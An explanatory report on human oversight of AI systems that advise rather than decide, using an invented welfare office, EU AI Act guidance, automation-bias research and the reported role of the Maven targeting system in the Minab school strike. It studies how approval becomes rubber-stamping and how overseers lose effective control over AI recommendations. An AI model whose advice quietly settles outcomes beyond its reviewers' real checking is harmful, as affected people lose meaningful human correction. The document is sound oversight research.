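# Human oversight requirements for AI systems that inform but do not make final decisions

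## Background on AI advice and the people who use it

Many AI systems inform decisions about people without making them. A bank's software scores a loan application, a hospital tool suggests a diagnosis, or a recruitment program ranks candidates, and then a person decides. An AI system is advisory if its output goes to a person whose job is to decide. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the older term "decision-support system". *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), an EDPS briefing on automated decisions, classes such systems as partially automated because they help people analyse data and weigh options but leave the choice to them.

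Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system in use. Several legal systems require it for some advisory systems but not others. How much oversight they require often depends on how much the system's output influences the decision and whether the person could really have decided differently. To illustrate both factors, the rest of this report uses the invented example of a welfare office that decides on applications for benefits.

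### From output to decision

Somebody who has lost a job applies for unemployment benefit. They submit a form with payslips and a bank statement, and the office's software adds their tax record. An AI system processes all of this and shows its output to an officer, who may or may not also read the file before deciding. The office then sends the applicant a letter and, if the officer has approved the claim, starts the payments.

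As the EDPS points out, a decision-support system typically determines which data are relevant and draws inferences from them before it displays a result. The result therefore depends on several smaller choices that an officer doesn't see when looking at, for example, a fraud score of 78.

What appears on the screen can be one of four things.

Retrieved information is existing material that the system finds, such as the section of the statute that applies, the applicant's age, or a payslip from March. A summary of the file also counts as retrieved information, but any summary omits some material, and the system determines what is omitted.

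A score is an estimate of something the office doesn't know, such as whether an applicant is hiding income. A ranking puts cases in order by such estimates, so that officers reach some before others. With either one, an officer still has to decide what to do about a case, unless the office has a rule such as sending everyone who scores above 70 to the investigators. Under that rule, the score largely determines what happens.

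A recommendation specifies an outcome, either grant or refuse. The officer can follow it or depart from it, and a departure is called an override.

Last comes a decision that takes effect. It changes the applicant's position with no further human act.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, divide outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A fraud score is a prediction, and a machine-written summary is content. (The guidelines also describe predictions as needing the least human involvement of the four, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of decisions as fully automated.) They clearly separate recommendations from decisions, the distinction that matters most here. They give the example of software that proposes a candidate to hire,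 and add, "If these recommendations are automatically applied, they become decisions." An office can therefore turn advice into a decision without changing the model or its output, so nobody can tell the two apart by inspecting the model alone.

### Provider, deployer, reviewer and affected person

The provider develops the system or puts it on the market. The deployer, which is the welfare office in the example, uses it under its own authority. One organisation can be both. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed people who build, sell and use AI. Some of those working on public benefits represented organisations that filled both roles.

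The provider also states the system's intended purpose, meaning the use described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This differs from the system's internal technical objective. In the Commission's example, an office assistant program has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. The stated purpose can also differ widely from the buyer's planned use. A provider may sell a tool for "background information only" to an office that plans to use it to clear a backlog of several thousand claims.

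The reviewer is the person who receives the AI system's output and decides the case. The EDPS uses the term "operator", which it defines as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. Because one would want to check for that training and authority rather than assume them, "reviewer" here includes people who lack either or both.

The affected person is the applicant, who has the most to lose and often knows the facts best. The applicant may not know that an AI system took part. The EDPS notes that people are not always aware of automated decision-making about them, and an applicant can learn little about the system's role from a letter with an officer's name at the bottom.

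The provider and the deployer of an AI system share responsibility for how well the reviewer works. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the provider controls the system's design, interface and instructions, while the deployer controls things like workload and the working environment. For example, a deployer might give an officer eighty files to finish by five o'clock, on a screen the provider designed so that "Accept" takes one click and "Reject" takes a written explanation.

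Both choices can contribute to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This bias comes up wherever people work with automated advice. It leads to errors of commission, in which the reviewer acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which the reviewer fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat the presence of contrary evidence as part of the concept of automation bias. An officer who signs a wrong refusal when a payslip in the file contradicts it may well show automation bias. If nothing in the file contradicts the refusal, the officer has made the same mistake for a different reason, and a warning about bias would not have helped.

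### Why laws classify systems before use

Classification assigns an AI system to a risk category before anyone uses it, and the category determines which duties apply. A legislature could instead let a welfare office use whatever software it likes and leave the courts to judge each decision when somebody complains. Courts still judge individual decisions where classification exists, which raises the question of why a legislature would add the earlier step.

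Scale is one reason. Suppose the office handles 50,000 applications a year and its system wrongly advises refusal in 2% of them. If the officers follow the advice, they will wrongly refuse 1,000 applications a year. Each of those applicants would have to suspect an error, find out how to appeal and get by without the money in the meantime. Even those who win may have missed rent payments while they waited. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, whom the EDPS quotes on this point, argues that remedies after the event are not enough on their own because the harm can be vast and irreversible.

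Smuha also argues that the fault can lie in a system's design, which an appeal against one decision doesn't correct. If the system counts a late wage payment as current income, the next applicant who was paid late will face the same mistake. Somebody had to decide how the software would treat "income", and Smuha regards such translation of law into code as a normative and political choice that needs scrutiny when people make it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports a related view from the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, that rules applied in advance let a society deal collectively with the design of AI systems and may prevent harm that a lawsuit could only compensate.

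*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) also says that acting in advance has become the prevailing approach to governing AI.

Classification also keeps legal duties proportionate to risk. Most software that counts as AI is fairly harmless, and holding every spam filter to the standards of a benefits system would waste a great deal of effort. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the AI Act's approach as a legislative technique for keeping duties proportionate, though it finds that important provisions of the Act fall short of that aim. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be in the high-risk category, which has the heaviest duties short of a ban.

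The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes a more useful definition for advisory systems, in which risk arises from using a system to answer a particular question rather than from the system itself. This risk depends on the output's influence, meaning how much weight it carries next to other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. The consequence depends on how severe and how probable the harm would be, and on whether anyone could detect the error before the harm occurs. For example, a fraud score has low influence if an officer reads it after an hour with the file, and high influence if the officer reads nothing else. The consequence for the applicant is equally serious in both cases.

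Classifying risk in advance is also difficult here. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated risk categories cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once a system is in use, so the law needs better remedies afterwards. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) adds that a model with a low risk rating can do serious damage once an organisation builds it into a longer chain of decisions, and that companies learn to design around the categories. Neither argument is a good reason to drop classification, and Smuha, for one, wants stronger remedies as well as earlier controls. But the second argument is a particular problem for advisory systems, because their influence depends on the habits of the office that uses them, and those habits may not exist yet when the provider classifies the system.

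### One welfare office, five designs

The office in the running example could buy its AI tool in any of five designs. The applicants, benefit rules and officers would be the same whichever it chose.

| Design | What the system does | Kind of output | What the officer does | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Retrieves the relevant legal provisions | Retrieved information | Applies them to the file and decides | No decision issues |
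| B | Summarises the applicant's file | Retrieved information, in condensed form | Reads the summary and decides | No decision issues |
| C | Gives the applicant a fraud-risk score | Score | Takes the score into account and decides | No decision issues |
| D | Recommends grant or refusal | Recommendation | Signs, or overrides | No decision issues |
| E | Refuses automatically after 24 hours | Decision that takes effect | May object within the 24 hours | The refusal issues |

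One applicant can illustrate all five. She lost a warehouse job on 31 March, and her last wages reached her bank account on 10 April. The tax record shows the income in April, but a payslip in the file shows that she earned it in March, and she qualifies for benefit under the office's rules.

Design A retrieves the general provision on income but misses the one on late wages. An officer who knows the rules will probably notice the omission. Design B produces a summary that lists the April income but leaves out the payslip, so the officer has to open the file to find the problem, which the summary is meant to make less necessary. In design C, the mismatch between the applicant's form and the tax record raises her fraud score. This gives the officer a suspicion about her, but no stated reason that could be checked against the payslip. Design D recommends refusal, and the officer only has to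 sign.

Design E starts from the same mistaken conclusion as Design D, but the refusal goes out unless somebody steps in. If the officer is on sick leave, the applicant's case is delayed in D and lost in E. The officer in D is a gate, meaning no decision goes out until the officer acts, while the officer in E is a switch, who can only stop a decision that would otherwise go out.

These designs resemble systems that providers and public bodies already have in mind. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guidance page on the AI Act, include a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions, a tool that summarises medical reports, software that flags applications for possible fraud, a system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit, and one that generates the eligibility decision itself. The tools FRA examined include one that transcribes and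 summarises conversations between benefit applicants and case workers. Only the 24-hour window in design E has no counterpart in these examples.

On paper, a human makes the final decision in designs A to D, and an officer's name appears on each letter. One FRA interviewee, who worked on a system that assigns health-related classifications in benefit cases, first said that an individual makes the decision, but then wondered whether "one just presses the button" and accepts what the AI suggests. The interviewee was unsure what that would mean for the system's legal category. The remaining questions are when a human actually makes the decision, and what the legal consequences are in either case.

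## What it means for a person to hold the final decision

Final decision authority is the power to settle the outcome of a case, including by departing from the system's advice. In design D of the welfare office, the officer seems to have this power because no letter goes out without a signature, but a signature doesn't show whether the officer read the recommendation before signing. Whether someone holds the final decision therefore depends both on when they act in the process and on whether their action responds to the facts of the case.

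### Gates and switches

Writers on AI often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but use both phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that people apply "in the loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux propose defining the terms by cause and effect.

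They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They compare such a person, like the officer in design D, to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override the result. They compare this person, like the officer in design E, to a switch. Someone who can do neither is out of the loop, like a driver whose car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it.

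A decision that requires a person's signature cannot take effect without it, even if signing becomes routine. Older scales that rank systems by their level of automation place an approval requirement and a veto window one step apart, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between the two.

Overseers also differ in when they can intervene. A supervisor who reviews refusals before they are sent can stop the letter to an applicant whose wages arrived late. A manager who audits last month's refusals can only change how the system treats later applicants. Baum and Laux call these roles synchronous and asynchronous, and they add an anticipatory role for someone who sets limits before the system runs and revises them afterwards. Only the synchronous role can change the current decision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses the same taxonomy to describe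 tutors who review logs of students' conversations with an AI. The tutors give feedback after the student has already read any wrong answers.

### Approving and overseeing

Baum and Laux claim that human oversight under the AI Act is a corrective role. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene where necessary to substantially reduce the risks from AI. The overseer does this from outside the process that produces the decision. An officer who has to click "approve" is part of that process, and the click doesn't by itself make the officer an overseer.

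The same officer can decide individual cases and watch for patterns across them. After signing off the day's cases, for example, the officer might notice three refusals involving late wages and report the pattern to the provider. Baum and Laux accept this arrangement but worry that somebody who helps run a process lacks the distance to supervise it, so they suggest that a different person should look for patterns.

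*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) defines oversight more broadly, as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. For a tool that advises a university admissions committee, the paper suggests it might be enough that the person can disregard its output and report problems to the provider. (Baum is an author of both papers.) This broader usage is closer to how most people talk, and it does no harm as long as nobody treats a compulsory signature as proof of oversight.

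Knowing that nothing happens until a person acts also tells us little about how that person thinks. Baum and Laux distinguish judgement formed beside a system from judgement formed through it. A judge who weighs a risk score against the rest of the case forms a judgement beside the system, and could in principle have reached the same view without the score. A surgeon who uses an augmented-reality display to see the boundaries of a tumour forms a judgement through the system, because the surgeon could not see them that way without it.

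Design B is one of the intermediate cases. The officer could open the file and form an independent view, but on a busy day will probably rely on the summary. That officer may deliberate carefully and still never learn that there was a payslip.

### Formal and effective authority

Well before AI advice became a concern, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a subordinate proposes a project, and a superior can always overrule the proposal. The superior learns what the possible projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. A superior who knows the values picks the project that is worth most to the superior. A superior who doesn't know them accepts an informed subordinate's proposal,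 because a blind choice might well be worse.

The subordinate has real, or effective, authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though the superior always keeps the right to overrule. Suppose a welfare officer has time to study one file in ten (*E* = 0.1), and an AI system, in the role of subordinate, makes a recommendation in every case (*e* = 1). The system's recommendations then settle 90% of the cases.

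The superior in this model accepts the proposal because that is the best choice for a poorly informed person, not out of laziness. Aghion and Tirole give overload as a main reason why superiors are poorly informed. If the same is true of welfare officers, urging them to override more often would achieve little unless they also had time to read the files.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park adds that some of this authority may belong to the provider. In tests on 20 two-option business scenarios, Park compared versions of the Llama model before and after alignment training, which adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it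 a legitimate reason to. A buyer can rewrite the prompts but can't undo the training of a commercial model, so the provider may have narrowed the advice without ever seeing the case.

A person can also have formal authority that has no effect when they use it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to have an effect, such as a broken stop button. An override that the office's payment software ignores would be another example. For approval to be substantive in a research setting, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) requires that the person be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. Most of these requirements would apply equally to a benefits office.

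### A counterfactual test

A person had effective authority over a case if the outcome would have differed from the AI's advice had that advice been wrong in a way the file revealed. If the outcome would have followed the advice anyway, the advice settled the case, regardless of who signed the decision.

Under design D, the system recommends refusing the applicant who lost her warehouse job, but the payslip in her file shows that the recommendation is wrong. An officer passes the test if they would have found the payslip and granted the benefit, and fails if they would have signed the refusal anyway. The test also applies when the advice is right, because an officer who confirms a correct refusal has still exercised authority if they would have stopped a mistaken one.

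The condition about the file exists because it would be unfair to expect an officer to catch an error that nothing in the file contradicts. It covers the whole file, not just what appears on the screen. Otherwise, an officer in design B would pass by reading a summary that leaves out the payslip. The departure must also come from the evidence, because an officer who decides by tossing a coin will depart from bad advice half the time without exercising authority in any useful sense.

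The test builds on an older idea about responsibility. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains, one way to judge how responsible people are for an outcome is to ask whether their act made a difference, or would have made one in other possible situations. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, turn a person's contribution into a number:

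*Human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)*

Here *X* is the person's choice, *Y* is the system's output, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H(X)* is an observer's uncertainty about the choice, and *H(X|Y)* is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the output. The share is 0 if the output completely determines the choice and 1 if the two are independent.

In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer had people classify items with help from systems of varying quality, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with people's measured contributions to the outcome. They conclude that a person working with a system far better than they are will contribute little to the outcome, even if their formal role is major.

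That is plausible as a claim about contribution, but contribution is different from authority. The officer with the coin gets a perfect score of 1 because the system has no effect on the result. An officer who reads every file, ready to correct the system, but agrees with it because it is nearly flawless scores close to 0. A measure of who holds the final decision should score the second officer higher than the first.

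### Hard cases

An officer who signs eighty recommendations in a day has formal authority over all of them but effective authority over very few. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, warns that review becomes ceremonial sign-off when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. An officer who has enough time and access to the file but doesn't look at it holds the decision and neglects it. An officer who lacks either has only the right to sign. The applicant receives the same wrong refusal in both cases, but only the first is a reason to blame the officer.

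Design E is harder to judge because an officer who studied the file and agreed with the refusal leaves the same record as one who was on sick leave. Baum and Laux say that attentive non-intervention makes no causal difference to the refusal that goes out, but still has value because the attentive officer would have stopped a defective one. A switch can therefore pass the counterfactual test if somebody checks the file in time. The office could log whether anyone opened the file. It could also grant the application by default when no officer intervenes, so that a missed error would first harm the office instead of the applicant.

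Some welfare offices might automate grants and send only refusals to an officer. Whether a person holds the final decision then depends on which decision one means. The officer must approve each refusal but has no role in grants, unless somebody can check those before they take effect. Baum and Laux make a similar point about a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The office's arrangement seems generous to applicants, since the worst outcome requires a person's approval, but it may still harm them. If the system grants an applicant too little, the case counts as a grant and no officer sees it. If it grants her too much, she may have to pay the money back.

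Recruitment gives the clearest example of a decision made before the official one. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and a ranking tool shows the recruiter the top 20. The recruiter reads all 20 applications carefully, ignores the tool's order and hires the person it ranked seventeenth. The recruiter holds the final decision for those 20 applicants. But if nobody opens the other 280 applications, the ranking alone determines their outcome. If the tool missed a required licence on the CV of the applicant ranked 150th, the error would be visible in the file, but the outcome would stay the same because nobody opened it. The recruiter therefore fails the test for that applicant.

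Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often begins before any final decision, when a system turns merit into a score and so shapes which options seem realistic. The choice of shortlist also affects the result. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) simulated a two-stage process in which an algorithm picked a shortlist and a hiring manager then chose the candidates they rated highest. The diversity of the outcome varied considerably across the seven screening algorithms tested.

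Errors among the 280 are also unlikely to come to light. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) notes that researchers can observe an applicant's hiring potential only if the applicant gets an interview. Still, the recruiter might not have screened better. Among interviewed applicants on whom the paper's models of human and algorithmic selection disagreed, 17 to 20% of those the algorithm favoured were eventually hired, compared with 5 to 8% of those the human model favoured. A good ranking is a reason to let a tool decide the 280 applications, but the recruiter would still not be the one deciding them. The recruiter could take back some of that authority by opening a random sample of the hidden applications.

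In a California lawsuit, job applicants are suing Workday, which sells hiring software to employers, for discrimination. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that the court held that a software vendor could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had delegated its traditional functions to the vendor. The functions at issue included rejecting candidates and advancing them to interview. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued in November 2026 that it "made none of the decisions" and that employers' recruiters and managers choose whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age-discrimination claim. The court has yet to rule on these arguments,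 and a hearing is due in March 2027. To assess Workday's account for a particular applicant, one would want to know whether a person ever saw the application. The name of the eventual hire can't show this.

### Why a 98% agreement rate proves little

An office cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether its officers are making the decisions themselves. If they follow 98% of the system's recommendations, they may be approving them without review, or the system may be right 98% of the time.

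Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 applications, and the system gives wrong advice in 20 of them. In the first office, the officers read every file and override exactly those 20, so no errors remain. In the second, they sign nearly everything and override 20 cases more or less at random. On average, they correct fewer than one of the system's errors and overturn more than 19 correct recommendations, which leaves about 39 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many as if the office had no officers. The agreement rate is 98% in both offices. The human share under Douer and Meyer's formula is also the same, about 14%, if grants and refusals are equally common and the overrides are evenly spread between them.

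What is missing is the officer's own view before seeing the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own:

*Reliance = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)*

Some researchers leave reliance undefined when a person's own judgment agrees with the AI's advice, because there is no way to tell which one the person followed. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) criticize simple agreement rates for the same reason in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They describe an alternative, the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer to match the advice.

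An office could collect this information by asking officers to record a provisional decision in a sample of cases. Suppose they initially disagree with the system in 100 of 1,000 cases and switch to its answer in 80 of those. Their reliance is 80%, and their final agreement rate is 98%. If they initially disagree in only 20 cases and never switch, their reliance is zero, but their final agreement rate is still 98%.

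Even a reliance of 80% isn't necessarily bad, since the system may have been right in all 80 cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases by whether the person or the system was right at the start. People over-rely on the system when they drop a correct judgement for wrong advice, and rely too much on themselves when they keep a wrong judgement against correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise treats reliance as appropriate when people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. The counterfactual test covers the part of this ability that protects an applicant from wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest controlled studies with planted errors, which would test it more directly than counting signatures.

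### Human advisers influence decisions too

This may seem to hold AI to a standard that no human adviser meets. A minister signs letters that civil servants drafted, and a senior doctor often relies on a junior's notes. In Aghion and Tirole's examples, which all involve people, top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when it arrives. If influence alone were enough to take a decision away from someone, hardly anyone with a staff would make their own decisions.

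Under the counterfactual test, an officer can start from the recommendation, find it persuasive, borrow its wording and still hold the final decision, provided that the payslip would have changed the outcome. An officer who signs a colleague's memo unread fails the test for the same reason as one who signs an AI recommendation unread. The objection is therefore right that the problem isn't unique to AI, but there is still a real distinction between influence and control.

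Deferring to an AI system may also be less sensible than deferring to the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model. There, a superior can safely accept a proposal because the subordinate's interests overlap with the superior's, and a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends no project. An AI system may make a confident recommendation from a file it has misread. And if Park is right, the organisation may not know what priorities the provider's training has built into that recommendation.

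The definition helps less when a person forms a judgement through the system, because the test needs some evidence apart from the advice. If the welfare office keeps only a machine-written summary of an interview, nobody can tell from the file what the summary left out, so the test can't be applied to that omission. Long use of a system can also change how a person reads the evidence. An officer who has worked with fraud scores for years may see the payslip in the file and take it for part of the deception. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger has similarly come to depend on the system's alerts, even when the doctor overrides them. It is hard to say how much of the final decision such a person still holds. Keeping the original interview recording would at least give another officer something to check.

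## Where advice ends and autonomous action begins

Engineers were dividing decisions between people and computers long before welfare offices could buy AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways to operate a remote-controlled undersea vehicle and ranked the possible divisions of labour between operator and computer on a ten-level scale. Their table runs to three pages, so most people use a condensed version, such as the one in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which goes roughly as follows.

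| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Picks one |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Picks from the shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or does something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or declines |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a limited time for a veto | May veto |
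| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and determines whether to inform the person | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

Design D of the welfare office belongs at level 5, assuming the officer's signature sends the letter. Design E, with its 24-hour window for objections, belongs at level 6. Designs A, B and C fit the levels badly. None of them proposes an outcome, so all three belong at level 1, the same level as an office with no software, even though an officer who sees a fraud score of 78 will probably read the file with more suspicion than one who doesn't.

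A system can also operate at two levels at once. The recruitment tool that shows a recruiter 20 of 300 applicants is at level 3 for those 20, because it narrows the options and the recruiter picks. It is closer to level 8 for the other 280, because it has already screened them out and the recruiter learns who they were only by looking for them.

### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own degree of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

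| Design | Acquiring | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Software finds the legal provisions | Officer | Officer | Only after the officer decides |
| B | Software picks material from the file | Software condenses it | Officer | Only after the officer decides |
| C | Software gathers the form and tax record | Software estimates the risk of fraud | Officer | Only after the officer decides |
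| D | Software gathers the file | Software assesses the claim | Software proposes, officer signs or overrides | Only after the officer signs |
| E | Software gathers the file | Software assesses the claim | Software chooses refusal | Software refuses unless the officer objects |

In design C, the software could compare every applicant's form with the tax record overnight, without staff present, but it still couldn't refuse anyone. The design can automate almost all of the analysis without automating any of the action because a score has no effect until a person or a rule, such as an automatic cut-off at 70, connects it to an outcome.

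Leaving the last stage to people doesn't protect them from mistakes at earlier stages, such as the payslip missing from design B's summary. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The officer in design C no longer compares forms with tax records but has to work out when to ignore a score, which is a different skill.

### From approval to veto

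At level 5 of the scale, in the wording Baum and Laux quote, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. A person who does nothing therefore blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

Suppose the system advises refusal in 1,000 cases a week and is wrong in 20 of them. In either design, the officers have time to read 600 of the files and catch every mistake in the ones they read. In design D, the other 400 cases wait, so no wrong refusal goes out. In design E, the other 400 refusals go out unread, and about eight of them are wrong.

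Moving from level 3 to level 4 gives a person fewer options to look at, but the person still has to do something before anything happens. At level 6, the system can act without the person doing anything, so the step to that level changes the officer's role in kind.

But design D keeps its advantage only if the office tolerates a queue. Four hundred cases a week soon add up, and the eight people among them who qualify for benefit are waiting without money. If a manager tells the officers to clear the backlog by Friday, they will probably sign all 400, including the same eight wrong refusals that design E would have sent. *AI and Human Oversight* would reserve supervision without approval for low-risk systems, such as software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. Refusing someone's unemployment benefit is hard to describe as low-risk, so on that view the office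 should hire more officers before it considers design E.

### Software that nominates targets

American military policy distinguishes between advising and acting by what a weapon can do without an operator. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets an operator has selected.

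A program that gives officers a list of buildings to bomb is not a weapon under these definitions, even if it finds the buildings, ranks them and suggests a missile for each, because people engage the targets. The laws of war apply to the resulting strike, but the directive's special checks on autonomous weapons don't apply to the list.

The Maven Smart System is software of this kind. It descends from Project Maven, which Google designed to help analysts review huge quantities of video (Defense One, 2026). Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected, and Palantir took over the work. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets in the war on Iran and to help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Of the four stages, Maven carries out the gathering of information, its analysis and part of the choosing.

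Newsweek reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't show how long people spent on each target. A hundred teams working in parallel would have had ten targets each and more than two hours per target, and staff may have vetted many of the sites before the war began. We would need to know how many people reviewed the list, and when, to tell whether they had time to exercise judgment.

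### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission found that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other reports put the death toll at about 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. President Trump had earlier tried to blame Iran, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. By September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

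The evidence on Maven's part in the strike comes mainly from unnamed sources. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, people involved in the military's internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and that Maven then recommended it for attack. They also said that some staff at US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, and that intelligence databases weren't connected to each other.

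Others reject the idea that AI was to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign said the fault was human. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that, in his own assessment, a person made the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, also insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

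These accounts can be reconciled, because software can recommend a target from a record that some people failed to update, and another person can then approve the strike. Officers with the same out-of-date record might have chosen the school even without Maven. Crootof (2026) compares the Minab strike with two earlier ones in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, and calls Minab a preventable tragedy "with an AI twist". But someone who spends hours on a target list has more chances to notice a playground than someone who spends minutes on it.

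Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures are too old to be strong evidence of the system's accuracy in 2026. They also measure errors in recognising objects, whereas the reported failure at Minab was an old label on a building.

US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Defense One explains that Claude was one part of the larger Maven system. No public evidence links Claude to the choice of the school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike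 (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation of the Iran school strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Congressman Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, but according to Newsweek, the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

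Even if a person approved the strike, they held the final decision only if they would have rejected the target had the file shown the advice to be wrong. At Minab, that depends largely on what counts as the file. An officer who checked the record Maven used would have found the school listed as a military site, so the recommendation would have looked correct. Seeing the missed note as well would have given the officer a reason to stop. If the military kept that note where the people approving targets couldn't easily find it, those people had the formal authority to reject the target but lacked the information that would have led them to do so.

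The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The Decoder mentions the idea of automatically checking proposed targets against public services such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. This seems worth doing, since the officers apparently lacked a second source. But it could also make them less inclined to check targets themselves, because a target that one AI system selected and another verified will seem safer to strike than it may be.

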